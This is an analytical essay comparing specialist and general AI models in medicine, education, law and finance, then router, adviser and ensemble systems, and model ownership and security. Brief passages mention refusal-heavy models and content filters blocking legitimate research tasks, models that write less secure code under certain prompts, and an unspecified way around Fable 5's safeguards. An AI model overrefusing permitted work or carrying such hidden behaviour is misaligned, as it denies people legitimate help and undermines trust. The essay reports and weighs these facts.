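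Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, asked models to write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses, papers that pool the results of earlier studies. They compared Google's Gemma with MedGemma, a version adapted to medicine, both with 27 billion parameters. AI judges scored the conclusions from 0 to 5, and their scores closely tracked those of human graders on a sample. When the models worked from memory, MedGemma scored 2.17 and Gemma 1.77. When they could read the abstracts of the pooled studies, the scores were 2.72 and 2.58, so the gap shrank from 0.40 to 0.14 and was no longer statistically significant. Reading the abstracts raised Gemma's score about twice as much as medical training had raised it from memory. A stronger general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 2.90 from memory, higher than MedGemma's score with the abstracts.

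Medical training didn't make MedGemma better at detecting false findings in its sources either. When Ha and colleagues reversed the findings in the abstracts, every model wrote a fluent but false conclusion, and MedGemma's score fell to 1.00.

Smaller models have more to gain from specialist training. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of three models on 5.1 billion words of German medical text, then blended each one with its original version to restore its ability to follow instructions. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters rose from 59.1% to 65.3% on German medical exams. On open-ended answers, its win rate against a general model with 24 billion parameters rose from 9% to 31%, though it still lost most of the time.

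The same treatment raised the 24-billion-parameter model's exam score only from 71.9% to 74.9%, and the AI judge preferred the untreated version's open-ended answers. Training on one field can also damage other skills. One adapted 7-billion-parameter model mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, compared with 12 before adaptation.

Occasionally a medical model does worse than a general one even on medical language. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a version fine-tuned for medicine. The general model chose the right definition of a medical term 76.1% of the time and the medical model 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The general model was also better at judging whether a word in a patient's notes was jargon, at 58.8% correct against 53.1%. The medical model got 368 words wrong that the general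 one got right, and in 367 of those cases it called an ordinary word jargon. It had apparently learned to treat anything in a clinical note as specialised. The comparison covers only one fine-tuned model, and another developer might have avoided the problem.

### Education: specialists that lead nowhere

*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general models and two built for education. The education models are InnoSpark-235B, a large general model with further training in teaching, and Safe-InnoSpark, a variant with added safety training. The benchmark has four parts. The first covers general knowledge and reasoning, and the second covers safety, including whether a model declines requests that a teacher should decline. The third, "basic education", covers teaching tasks such as planning a lesson or tutoring a simulated student. The fourth, "cultivation", covers judgement,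 such as choosing the response that would best support a discouraged pupil. The table shows six of the nine models.

| Model | General | Safety | Basic education | Cultivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93.4 | 70.2 | 94.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 94.4 | 75.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.9 | 78.5 | 92.7 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5 | 89.7 | 84.9 | 71.5 |
| InnoSpark-235B | 74.2 | 78.0 | 87.5 | 65.9 |
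| Safe-InnoSpark | 68.0 | 87.6 | 87.3 | 65.2 |

The education models came sixth and seventh of nine on basic education and last on cultivation. Jiang and colleagues consider them among the strongest education models available, and write that general models matched or passed them within months through ordinary updates. The study didn't include the base model that InnoSpark started from, so the results don't show how much the teaching data helped. The basic education part has only 45 items, so its scores don't clearly separate the specialists from the mid-ranked models, but they make it unlikely that the specialists have a lead the test missed.

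The specialists' one strong result is Safe-InnoSpark's safety score of 87.6, which ranked third of nine. It refused 99.7% of the requests that the benchmark's designers thought a model should refuse, while the American models refused 40% to 50%. Some of those requests concern content that is sensitive mainly in China. Training for one country's rules can therefore give a specialist an advantage that remains as general models improve, though a developer elsewhere might not want it.

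### Law: Harvey's second attempt

Harvey had a lead over general models, lost it, and has since gone back to training models. In 2024 it worked with OpenAI on a custom model trained further on US case law. Lawyers who compared its answers with GPT-4's preferred the custom model 97% of the time. In May 2025 Harvey reported that seven general models now beat the system it had first tested on BigLaw Bench, its own test of legal work, less than a year earlier. Three of the seven came from companies other than OpenAI, and Harvey began offering its customers models from several developers.

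Harvey has since published a harder test, the Legal Agent Benchmark, with 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law. Each task gives the agent a short request, written as if by a partner at a law firm, and a folder of a client's documents. The agent searches the documents and produces finished work, such as a memo or a marked-up contract. An AI judge then checks the work against yes-or-no criteria written by experts, about 60 per task. The mean score is the average share of criteria met, and the all-pass score counts only the tasks on which the agent met every criterion.

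The average score and the all-pass score can differ widely. Claude Opus 4.7 met 91.1% of the criteria on average and passed 14% of tasks. If it had met each of 60 criteria independently with a 91.1% probability, it would have passed only 0.4% of tasks (0.911⁶⁰), so its misses must be concentrated in some tasks. A model can therefore raise its all-pass score by meeting every criterion in more tasks, even if its average barely changes.

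In June 2026 Fireworks AI, which sells training and hosting for open-weight models, published results on 100 of the tasks. It had run Kimi K2.6 on the benchmark, kept the attempts that met the criteria and fine-tuned the model on them. The last column shows the cost of the run divided by the number of tasks passed.

| Model | Tasks passed, of 100 | Mean score | Cost of the run | Cost per task passed |
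|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 86.3% | $75 | $6.82 |
| Kimi K2.6, fine-tuned | 15 | 87.6% | $84 | $5.60 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 89.2% | $121 | $10.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 89.2% | $560 | $50.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 91.1% | $954 | $68.14 |

The one-task difference between the fine-tuned model and Opus is too small to show which is better, since a pass rate of 15 in 100 has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Opus also met more of the criteria on average. The cost difference is too large to be chance, but much of it comes from the models' prices rather than the legal training, since K2.6 was just as cheap without that training. A worker-and-adviser system that Fireworks tested on the same tasks did better than any model in the table.

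In August 2026 Harvey announced its own model, Tenet, which starts from Kimi K3. Harvey and Fireworks trained it by reinforcement learning on about 1,750 tasks built like those in the benchmark. For each task, the model made eight separate attempts, and another AI model, Kimi K2.6, graded them. Harvey describes a reward with three parts:

$$r = w_1 \times (\text{share of criteria met}) + w_2 \times (\text{legal issues solved}) + \text{bonus if every criterion is met}$$

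The bonus targets the all-pass score. An attempt that meets 49 of 50 criteria scores only two points below a perfect one on the first term, but a law firm can't send out a memo that misses a serious risk. Training compared each attempt with its group's average and made the behaviour of the better ones more likely. A small extra term favoured shorter documents. Harvey trained a rank-64 LoRA correction across the whole network, including the experts, on about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months. That is over 200,000 chip-hours, so most law firms can't afford to train this kind of specialist, even though it skips pretraining.

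Fireworks AI reports that Tenet passed 19.7% of held-out tasks, compared with 10.8% for K3. Tenet cost slightly more per task ($5.92 against $5.62), but the cost per task passed fell from about $52 to $30. It came second on the benchmark. On a related set of 50 contract tasks, its score rose from 9.3% to 11.3%, a gain of only one task.

The training seems to have taught working habits more than law. Harvey attributes the gains to more detailed answers and better citations, and Tenet's scores on tests of legal knowledge hardly changed. Such habits can carry over to other tests. On Redline Bench, a contract negotiation test that wasn't part of the training, Tenet scored 55.5% and K3 scored 49.3%. On APEX Agents, a test of corporate law work, the companies report a rise from 58.8% for K3 to 74.0% for Tenet, but Harvey ran Tenet in its own harness, the software around the model. When Harvey ran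 K3 in the same harness, it scored 67.5%, so training accounts for 6.5 of the 15.2 points and the harness for the rest.

Narrower jobs may suit specialists better. Harvey trained GLM-5.2 to extract information from up to 10,000 documents at a time and put it in a table. The trained model beat the strongest alternatives by 3.6 points on answers and 12.1 on citations, for about a tenth of the cost. Its advantage was largest on price and on citations, a formatting skill that a judge can check.

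Harvey wrote the benchmark and trained on tasks with the same structure, which would favour Tenet even though Harvey kept the test tasks out of training. K3 is still a useful comparison because it is the stronger base model, and general progress helped little here. K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as the earlier K2.6, but it passed 10.8% of the held-out tasks, while K2.6 had passed 11 of Fireworks' 100. The two sets of tasks differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign that the newer general model had matched the gains from legal training.

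### Finance: an advantage built on labels

Bridgewater's model, which learned from investors' labels, is the clearest case of a specialist beating the general models of its day. The six tasks included judging whether a central bank document signals a change in interest rates and finding where the boilerplate in an email begins. Its accuracy of 84.7%, against 78.2% for the best general model, gives a reduction in errors of

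$$\frac{21.8 - 15.3}{21.8} = 0.298$$

On 1,000 documents, the general model would make 218 mistakes and the specialist 153. Because the specialist is right more often, its 13.8-fold saving per task rises to about 15-fold per correct answer (13.8 × 84.7/78.2).

The improvement depended on the training method as well as the labels. A standard form of reinforcement learning raised the base model's accuracy only to 73.5%, still below the best general model. Bridgewater then trained on one batch from each of the six tasks in turn, adopted a different loss function, and penalised the model for drifting too far from its best earlier version. Thinking Machines reports that removing any one of these changes lowered accuracy to between 72.2% and 74.6%. A firm with equally good labels but a less careful training method would have ended up behind the general models.

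In the test, GPT-5.4 was only marginally more accurate than GPT-5.2 and cost 43% more. The small gain fits the idea that general progress doesn't teach models to make these judgements. However, the comparison covers only a few months and doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since released. Bridgewater also did all the grading itself, using its own documents and its own investors' labels, and nobody outside the firm can repeat the test with a newer model.

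### Private information and checkable rewards

Private information, the usual explanation for a lasting lead, only partly fits these cases. Tenet improved without any of Harvey's customer data. If a firm can write its private information down, a general model can read it when needed, just as Gemma caught up with MedGemma once it had the abstracts. Bridgewater's advantage came from its investors' judgement, which they could pass on through labelled examples but not through instructions.

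Training on private documents can still save money. Harvey reports an experiment with about 100 million tokens of invented client files, in which a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model processed a firm's files in advance by writing a million tokens of notes and training on questions it generated from the files. It then did about as well as leading general models at finding relevant past work, at 90% lower cost per query, because it no longer had to search the whole collection each time. The specialist's lead is in price and speed, so a more capable general model would remove it only if that model were also much cheaper or could retain the files' contents too.

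Jiang and colleagues argue that specialisation has lasted best in mathematics, code and clinical diagnosis because these fields have correct answers that are easy to check and can be used in training. In education, no one agrees on the ideal response to a discouraged pupil, so training has no clear target. Education also has a great deal of public teaching material, which the next general model will already have been trained on.

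Specialised training works when there is a checkable reward, but developers of general models can use that reward too. In mathematics, Google replaced its Olympiad specialists with a general model within a year, probably because the answers that trained the specialists could train the general model too. A lasting lead seems to need a check that developers of general models can't easily get, such as Bridgewater's labels. Tenet's lead looks more exposed because Harvey's benchmark is public and a developer of general models could write thousands of similar tasks.

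### How soon a better general model arrives

A specialist also has to earn back its cost before a newer model replaces it. Suppose, with invented prices, that a general model costs 1.38 cents per document, a specialist costs 0.1 cents, and building the specialist, labels included, costs $100,000. Each document saves 1.28 cents, so the firm breaks even after about 7.8 million documents, which takes five months at 50,000 a day. If a general model of the same quality and price as the specialist appears after three months, the firm has lost money. If the new general model is more accurate but still expensive, the firm may well keep the specialist for routine work.

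The owner can also repeat the training on a newer base model. Harvey moved from its OpenAI model to a Kimi one, and it will still be able to use its list of tasks and criteria with whatever comes after K3. The labels and checks then matter more than any particular model, since the firm can replace the model and keep them. This works only while training still improves each new base model. The German medical results suggest that training may add less as base models improve, since the gain on exams fell from 6.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 3.0 for the 24-billion-parameter model. Seto and colleagues' formula for the loss of specialised models similarly predicted a smaller benefit from splitting larger models.

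### The bitter lesson and the common factor

Sutton's "bitter lesson" is the best-known reason to expect specialist models to lose their lead. His 2019 essay argues that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, building human knowledge into programs helped for a while, but search and learning methods using much more computation eventually did better.

BloombergGPT, Harvey's first custom model and the education models broadly fit that history, since a stronger general model overtook each of them. But Sutton's lesson is about methods, and the successful specialists of 2026 don't contradict it. Tenet learned by trial and error on 150 chips, much as a general model does in post-training. People supplied the criteria for grading its results but didn't program in how a lawyer reasons. The lesson does count against specialists whose advantage is facts that more pretraining would also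 supply, but it applies less to those whose advantage is judgements that no amount of computation could find in public text.

A second argument is that models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that a single common factor, which it interprets as general capability, accounts for much of the difference between models across many benchmarks. It also found a smaller pattern in which Anthropic's Claude models are relatively strong on agent tasks and weaker on vision and mathematics. If the common factor holds in every field, a general model that improves overall will also improve at law and medicine, and any specialist built on an old base model will fall behind.

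ELBench gives mixed support. Across its nine models, general capability correlated at 0.69 with cultivation, but only 0.39 with basic education and −0.35 with safety. Safety and basic education correlated at −0.83, possibly because models that refuse more are less helpful teachers. Nine models are too few to settle this, but no single factor could make all four scores rise together in that group. Epoch's factor comes from public benchmarks, which every developer can see and train towards. The small improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 on Bridgewater's private tasks suggests that scores there may not follow Epoch's factor. The most useful test would be rerunning those tasks with the general models released since June.

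## Systems that combine cheap and strong models

A firm that uses a cheap model for routine work needs a way to handle the requests that model would get wrong. A model router can send those requests straight to a stronger model. The cheap model can also do the work and ask the stronger one for advice, or the firm can send the same request to several models and merge their answers (an ensemble).

### Sending each request to one model

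The router, a small model or a set of rules, estimates how hard a request is before any of the main models sees it. The models it doesn't pick do no work. If the cheap model costs c per request, the strong one s and the router q, and the router sends a share r of requests to the strong model, the average cost is

$$q + (1-r)\,c + r\,s$$

Routing easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a strong model costs less than using the strong model for every request when q < (1 − r)(s − c), where q is the router's cost per request, r is the share of requests that are hard, and s and c are the costs per request of the strong and cheap models. For example, with invented prices of 1 cent for the cheap model, 10 cents for the strong one and 0.1 cents for the router, and with 30% of requests hard, the average cost per request is 3.8 cents instead of 10.

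Almost any router meets that condition, so whether it is worth using depends on its mistakes. Suppose the cheap model gets 40% of the hard requests right and the strong one 85%. Sending a hard request to the cheap model saves 9 cents but makes a wrong answer 45 percentage points more likely. On average, that loses money if a wrong answer costs the firm more than 20 cents (9/0.45). A law firm should therefore send a request to the strong model at the slightest doubt, while a chat service whose users can ask again can risk using the cheap model more often.

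People can also do the routing. According to *Shipping like a startup, regulated like a bank* (Abitbol, 2026), Revolut, a financial technology company, uses an open-weight GLM model on its own chips for coding by default and keeps frontier services for exceptions. When it earlier capped spending on Claude Code, engineers saved their tokens for difficult code. Because the company owns the chips, an extra request costs almost nothing, so engineers also use the model for the work that surrounds writing code. Coding time improved by about 60% after the move to GLM 5.1, but the comparison doesn't separate the model's effect from other causes.

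### OpenAI's router

OpenAI built a router into ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) promised that users would no longer need to choose the "right" model. The *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on how often users switched models, which answers they preferred and whether answers were correct. The first two signals miss some mistakes because users who believe a wrong answer have no reason to switch.

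OpenAI also used the router for safety, sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. In October 2025, it began sending them to an updated version of the fast model, which it said now handled them equally well (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*).

In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching models for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, giving them the fast model unless they asked for reasoning. In the release note, which devicebase reproduces, OpenAI said the change was "to maximize choice". Gizmodo attributed it to cost in the headline *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Both could be true, since every free question that the router sent to the reasoning model cost OpenAI money.

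In mid-2026, paying users could still turn the switching on or off, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI retired it for the Plus and Pro plans too, except for switching done for safety (OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*). Typing "think harder" no longer switches the model on those plans, although ChatGPT Business keeps an automatic setting. Subscribers now use a slider to set the amount of thinking, and GPT-6 Sol powers every level from Instant to Extra High (OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*).

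This partly fulfils OpenAI's plan, stated in the 2025 system card, to soon combine the fast and reasoning abilities in a single model. OpenAI gave no reason for the change in its September note, so the change is weak evidence about the router's accuracy. But OpenAI went back to letting subscribers choose even though it had a year of user feedback to train on.

### A cheap worker with a strong adviser

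A router has to judge a request before anyone has started on it. In a worker-and-adviser system, the cheap model does the whole task and calls the strong one as a tool when it is unsure or wants its work checked. The adviser replies, and the worker carries on. This is cheaper than running the strong model throughout if

$$c + r\,a < s$$

Here c is the cheap model's cost for the whole task, r is the average number of calls per task, a is the cost of one call and s is the cost of using the strong model for the whole task. If a call costs as much as a full run of the strong model, then a = s and the condition becomes r < 1 − c/s.

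In June 2026, Fireworks AI and Harvey tested this design on the same 100 legal tasks used to test the fine-tuned Kimi K2.6. GLM 5.1 searched, reasoned and drafted, and chose when to call Claude Opus 4.7 for advice. It made an average of 0.83 calls per task, usually while checking its work, and then took more steps in response to the advice.

| System | Tasks passed, of 100 | Cost of the run | Cost per task passed |
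|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 alone | 12 | $121 | $10.08 |
| GLM 5.1 with Opus 4.7 as adviser | 18 | $368 | $20.44 |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 14 | $954 | $68.14 |

The adviser added $247 over about 83 calls, or roughly $3 per call, including the worker's extra steps. The formula gives $1.21 + 0.83 × $2.98 = $3.68 per task, compared with $9.54 for Opus alone. If every call had cost as much as a full Opus run, the cost per task would have been $9.13, a saving of only 4%. The system therefore saves money because the calls are short, not because they are rare. At $3 per call, the worker could make about 2.8 calls per task before the system cost as much as Opus alone.

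GLM alone still costs the least per task passed. The six extra passes cost about $41 each, which is little for a finished legal memo, but a lawyer would have to read all 100 to find the 18 good ones. The lead over Opus is less certain than the saving, because a gap of four tasks in 100 could easily be due to chance.

Fireworks then tried a simpler version on three benchmarks, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the adviser. The worker finished the job, ran its own checks and asked for one review. The adviser could read the worker's steps and file changes but couldn't edit anything. Fireworks instructed it to distrust the worker's account, inspect the changes directly and rate its confidence in each problem from 0 to 100. Only problems rated 80 or more counted as critical, to keep the worker from wasting effort on trivial ones.

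| Benchmark | Gain for Kimi K2.6 | Gain for GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2 with adviser, compared with Opus doing the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software) | +4 points | +7 points | somewhat lower score, about a third of the cost |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | +8 points | +4 points | equal at about 80%, $3.50 against $6.61 per task |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | +1 point | +4 points | higher score, about 40% cheaper |

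Fireworks warns that each result covers only 60 to 100 tasks, so a single task moves a score by 1 to 1.8 points. It counts the Terminal-Bench result as a tie and Kimi's legal gain as no gain. The 7-point gain amounts to about four tasks. All six results point the same way, which would happen about once in 64 times if the adviser made no difference and the results were independent. They aren't independent, because both workers attempted the same tasks. Kimi K2.6 working alone passed 11 of 100 legal tasks in the first study and 8 in this one, so changes in the set-up can matter as much as the adviser.

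Fireworks has a commercial interest in the result, but it also reported variations that failed. Adding a call at the planning stage roughly doubled the number of calls and lowered Kimi's Terminal-Bench score from 72% to 63%. Having a model review its own work didn't help either. GLM-5.2's software score was 58% when it reviewed itself, 59% without a review and 66% with Opus reviewing. On Terminal-Bench, self-review lowered its score from 76% to 72%. The gain from review here therefore came from the stronger model's judgement.

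### Matching a frontier model at 7% of the cost

Nambiar (2026) claims a larger saving in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, a banking experiment that O'Reilly published on 4 December 2026. Nambiar observed that the same prompt can leave different models open to different failures, so the experiment adapted the instructions to each model and, in one configuration, sent difficult situations to a larger model. It measured success on tasks held back from the tuning, at three budget levels.

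The 7% covers only the cost of running the models, not developers' time. The method also works only if the developer can tell successful runs from failed ones. Suppose, with invented prices, that a frontier model costs 50 cents per customer conversation and the tuned system 3.5 cents. If the tuning takes $10,000 of engineers' time, the bank breaks even after about 21,500 conversations. A benchmark shows which runs failed, but a bank would have to pay people to read and label real conversations, which raises the break-even point.

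### Merging several models' answers

An ensemble sends each request to several models at once. In the version sold by OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, each model researches the question on the web and writes an answer. A judge model then lists where the answers agree, where they contradict each other and what they miss, and a final model uses that list to write one reply. Thomas reports in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* that this often takes two to three times as long as an ordinary call.

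The cost is the sum of all the panel's calls, plus the judge and the writer:

$$\sum_i c_i + c_{\text{judge}} + c_{\text{writer}}$$

An ensemble always costs more than any one of its members. It is worth using only if it replaces a single model that costs more than all the members combined, or if the better answer is worth the extra cost.

Thomas tested it on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten fields, each graded against about 39 criteria. TrustedRouter (2026), a competing service, repeated the test with a larger panel. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer for every panel below unless the table lists another writer. The budget panel consists of Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The five-model panel adds Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

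| System | OpenRouter's score | TrustedRouter's score |
|---|---|---|
| Five-model panel | | 70.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 + GPT-5.5 | 69.0 | |
| Opus 4.8 + GPT-5.5 | 67.6 | |
| Opus 4.8 + Opus 4.8 | 65.5 | |
| Fable 5 alone | 65.3 | |
| Budget panel | 64.7 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| Five-model panel, GPT-5.5 as writer | | 62.2 |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8 | 60.7 |

The budget panel came within a point of Fable 5 at half the cost. Fable 5's scores cover only 93 tasks because its content filters blocked the other seven.

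In *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again*, machine-learning researcher Andrew Trask argues from OpenRouter's result in June 2026 that no single system will ever again be the most capable. He reasons that different models make different mistakes, so combining them cancels some of the errors. If a company releases a stronger model, the ensemble can add it and move ahead again. Trask concedes that users wait longer for the first word, but says that the answer then arrives as fast as any other.

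The statistics behind the argument are sound for averages, but correlated errors limit the benefit, as they do when agents vote. If the models' errors are the same typical size and have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three models cuts the error variance by a third compared with one model, and averaging any number cannot cut it by more than half. A weighted average can also give weaker models zero weight, so with the right weights it is never worse than the best single model.

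Research reports can't be averaged, though, so a model has to judge them and write the final answer. When TrustedRouter kept the five-model panel but replaced Opus with GPT-5.5 as the writer, the score fell from 70.6 to 62.2, slightly below GPT-5.5 working alone. Having the right information in the panel's reports therefore didn't guarantee a gain.

The main objection to Trask is that much of the improvement comes from the extra calls. Two copies of Opus scored 6.7 points higher than one, and replacing one copy with GPT-5.5 added only 2.1 more. Thomas attributes much of the gain to the synthesis step and to the different searches each run makes. He also suspects that Opus alone would have scored higher if allowed more tool calls, which a second copy in effect provides. OpenRouter's results include no panel of two Fables, so they don't show whether GPT-5.5 helped Fable more than a second Fable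 would have.

Trask counts the Opus result in his favour because, he says, even copies of one model improve when combined. But a company can combine copies of its own model without a network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro has run several agents in parallel on parts of one question since October 2026. Thomas is more cautious than Trask and doesn't recommend the ensemble as a direct replacement for Fable or for coding models. DRACO has no long tasks, which he says are Fable's strength.

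Self-review failed in the Fireworks tests, but two copies of Opus did much better than one. This is probably because a reviewer reads existing work, while each copy in a panel does its own research and may find sources the other missed. Coding and command-line tasks also differ from open-ended research, where broader coverage earns more points.

A router can limit the cost of an ensemble by sending it only some requests. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) describes a router, part of an open-source project for running models, that lets an operator decide which requests go to the ensemble. If an ensemble costs six times as much as a single call, using it for 5% of requests raises the average cost by 25%, while using it for every request multiplies the cost by six.

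### Falling prices

General models get cheaper whether or not anyone combines them. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a system that cuts costs by a factor of x has a head start, in months, of

$$t = 12\,\frac{\ln x}{\ln 13}$$

| System | Cost reduction | Head start |
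|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 with adviser, Terminal-Bench | 1.9 times | 3 months |
| GLM 5.1 with adviser, legal tasks | 2.6 times | 4 to 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 with adviser, SWE-bench Pro | about 3 times | 5 months |
| Nambiar's banking system | about 14 times | 12 months |

A firm that needs only a fixed standard of work could get most of these savings by waiting a few months. Waiting doesn't help a firm that wants the best results available now, because Epoch's figure is for the price of matching a score that some model has already reached. Prices may also fall more slowly for tasks such as legal memos, which are unlike most benchmarks.

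The models inside a combination get cheaper too. If the prices of GLM and Opus both fell 13-fold, the legal system would still break even at 2.8 calls per task, but its saving per task would drop from $5.86 to 45 cents. Recovering $10,000 of engineering costs would then take about 22,000 tasks, up from 1,700 at 2026 prices. This favours combinations that are quick to rebuild. Fireworks publishes its adviser as a single file that a developer can connect to a new model, whereas instructions like Nambiar's, which are tuned to one model's failures, need redoing when the model changes.

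## Would relying on specialists spread control or reduce risk?

Even as prices fall, a firm may choose its own specialist over a general model to keep its knowledge out of other companies' products, or to have a model that nobody else can switch off. Some AI safety researchers also favour narrow systems because they expect a collection of limited tools to be easier to control than one general agent.

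### Keeping a firm's knowledge

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the case for ownership in *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, a post of 14 June 2026. He argues that general models can absorb a firm's expertise and turn it into something anyone can buy. Most of the value of AI would then go to "a few models that eat everything they see". He compares this with the outsourcing that hollowed out industrial economies while their output figures still looked fine, and expects that voters and governments wouldn't tolerate that outcome.

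Nadella proposes that each firm build a "learning loop" on top of whatever model it uses. The loop consists of private tests of the results the firm cares about, training tasks made from records of its own work, and a searchable store of what it knows. In a Latent Space interview, he adds that companies need private tests because developers can train their models to the maximum score on public ones. In his view, a firm has control if it can replace the general model without losing the "company veteran" expertise in its own system.

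The claim that general models absorb customers' expertise is the hardest to check. As Nolan (2026) reports in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, Nadella added in July that firms pay twice, once for tokens and again by handing over know-how through their prompts, their agents' use of tools and, above all, their corrections. Checking whether a laboratory trains on this material would require its contracts and records that outsiders can't see. A laboratory can also keep data without training on it. Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of customers' data for its Fable 5 model, and said the purpose was to study attacks on the model's safeguards.

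Bridgewater's experience supports Nadella's emphasis on corrections, because its model learned things from labels that it couldn't learn from instructions. A firm that sends a general model only documents and instructions may therefore give away less than one that also corrects the model's answers.

Nolan points out that Microsoft sells the kind of private cloud environment Nadella recommends. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, made a similar complaint that month and has a similar commercial interest. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"* reports that in March 2025 Nadella described models as becoming commodities, with the value in the products around them. He now emphasizes his fear that firms' knowledge will become a commodity.

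There is better evidence that a firm can change models and keep what it has learned, since Harvey can reuse its legal tasks and grading criteria on whatever base model follows Kimi K3. But few law firms can afford such training, and a firm that rents Harvey's model depends on Harvey instead of OpenAI. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026), in a *Financial Times* column that *Al Bayan* published in Arabic, suggest that the winners may be companies that build and maintain custom models for others. Javaid Sofi, replying to Nadella in ProMarket, warns that cloud providers could abuse their position in the same way unless firms can also move their learning loops between providers. Specialists spread control to firms that have the labels and weights and can choose where to run them, while other firms only change which supplier they depend on.

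### When a government withdraws a model

Two days before Nadella's post, a government order showed how quickly customers can lose a model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. The directive barred foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, which it did that evening.

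Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws without a workaround. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Customers regained access on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

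A firm running a model on its own chips would not have been affected. But that protection comes from having the weights, and a copy of Kimi K3 with no further training would have provided it as well as a specialist. A specialist hosted by a laboratory, as Harvey's first custom model was by OpenAI, is as exposed as any other hosted model. Customers without their own models could also have switched to Claude Opus 4.8 or Anthropic's other models, which stayed available (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The episode is good evidence for keeping a fallback but weaker evidence for training a specialist. Nolan reports that it led companies to consider using more than one supplier.

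Safety is a reason to prefer models that can be withdrawn. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as officials feared, the ability to remove it within hours would have been valuable, and nobody can do that to a model people have already downloaded. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July whose signatories include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, acknowledges that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. An open specialist gives its owner security of supply because no authority can take it back, but this also means a government lacks the power over it that was used on Fable 5.

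### Chinese base models

Firms that stop depending on American laboratories often start with a Chinese model, as Bridgewater and Harvey did. In a joint report published on 20 November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party call this trend a security risk. They compare it with the spread of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei through American phone networks. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairmen consider models harder to deal with than equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it and build it into other products under a new name.

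Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives details of three case studies:

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American infrastructure. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a Moonshot base. The public learned of this only after an outside developer identified the base.
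- DoorDash reported 25 families of Chinese models in more than trivial use. Replacing one of them inside a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash could move most other uses almost immediately.

DoorDash's answer weakens the Huawei comparison, because a firm can replace most of these models without removing any hardware. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so Beijing had no contract to cancel, and a downloaded copy keeps working whatever its developer does. The firms do depend on the developers for future versions. The chairmen say that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A firm cut off from new versions could keep its specialist, but it would have to either keep using the old version as general models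 improved or move its training to another base model.

A second worry is hidden behaviour. Bot Mutiny describes research the chairmen cite, in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A firm that fine-tunes such a model on legal memos has little reason to expect the training to remove that flaw, and it might not think to test for it. The case studies establish only that companies are exposed, and experiments are needed to find out how often such flaws survive specialist training.

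It's also uncertain how many specialists start from Chinese models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over one year on the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the report. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. But downloads and derivatives include experiments that nobody uses, so these figures don't show that most working specialists have a Chinese base. Some specialists, such as Google's MedGemma, aren't built on Chinese models.

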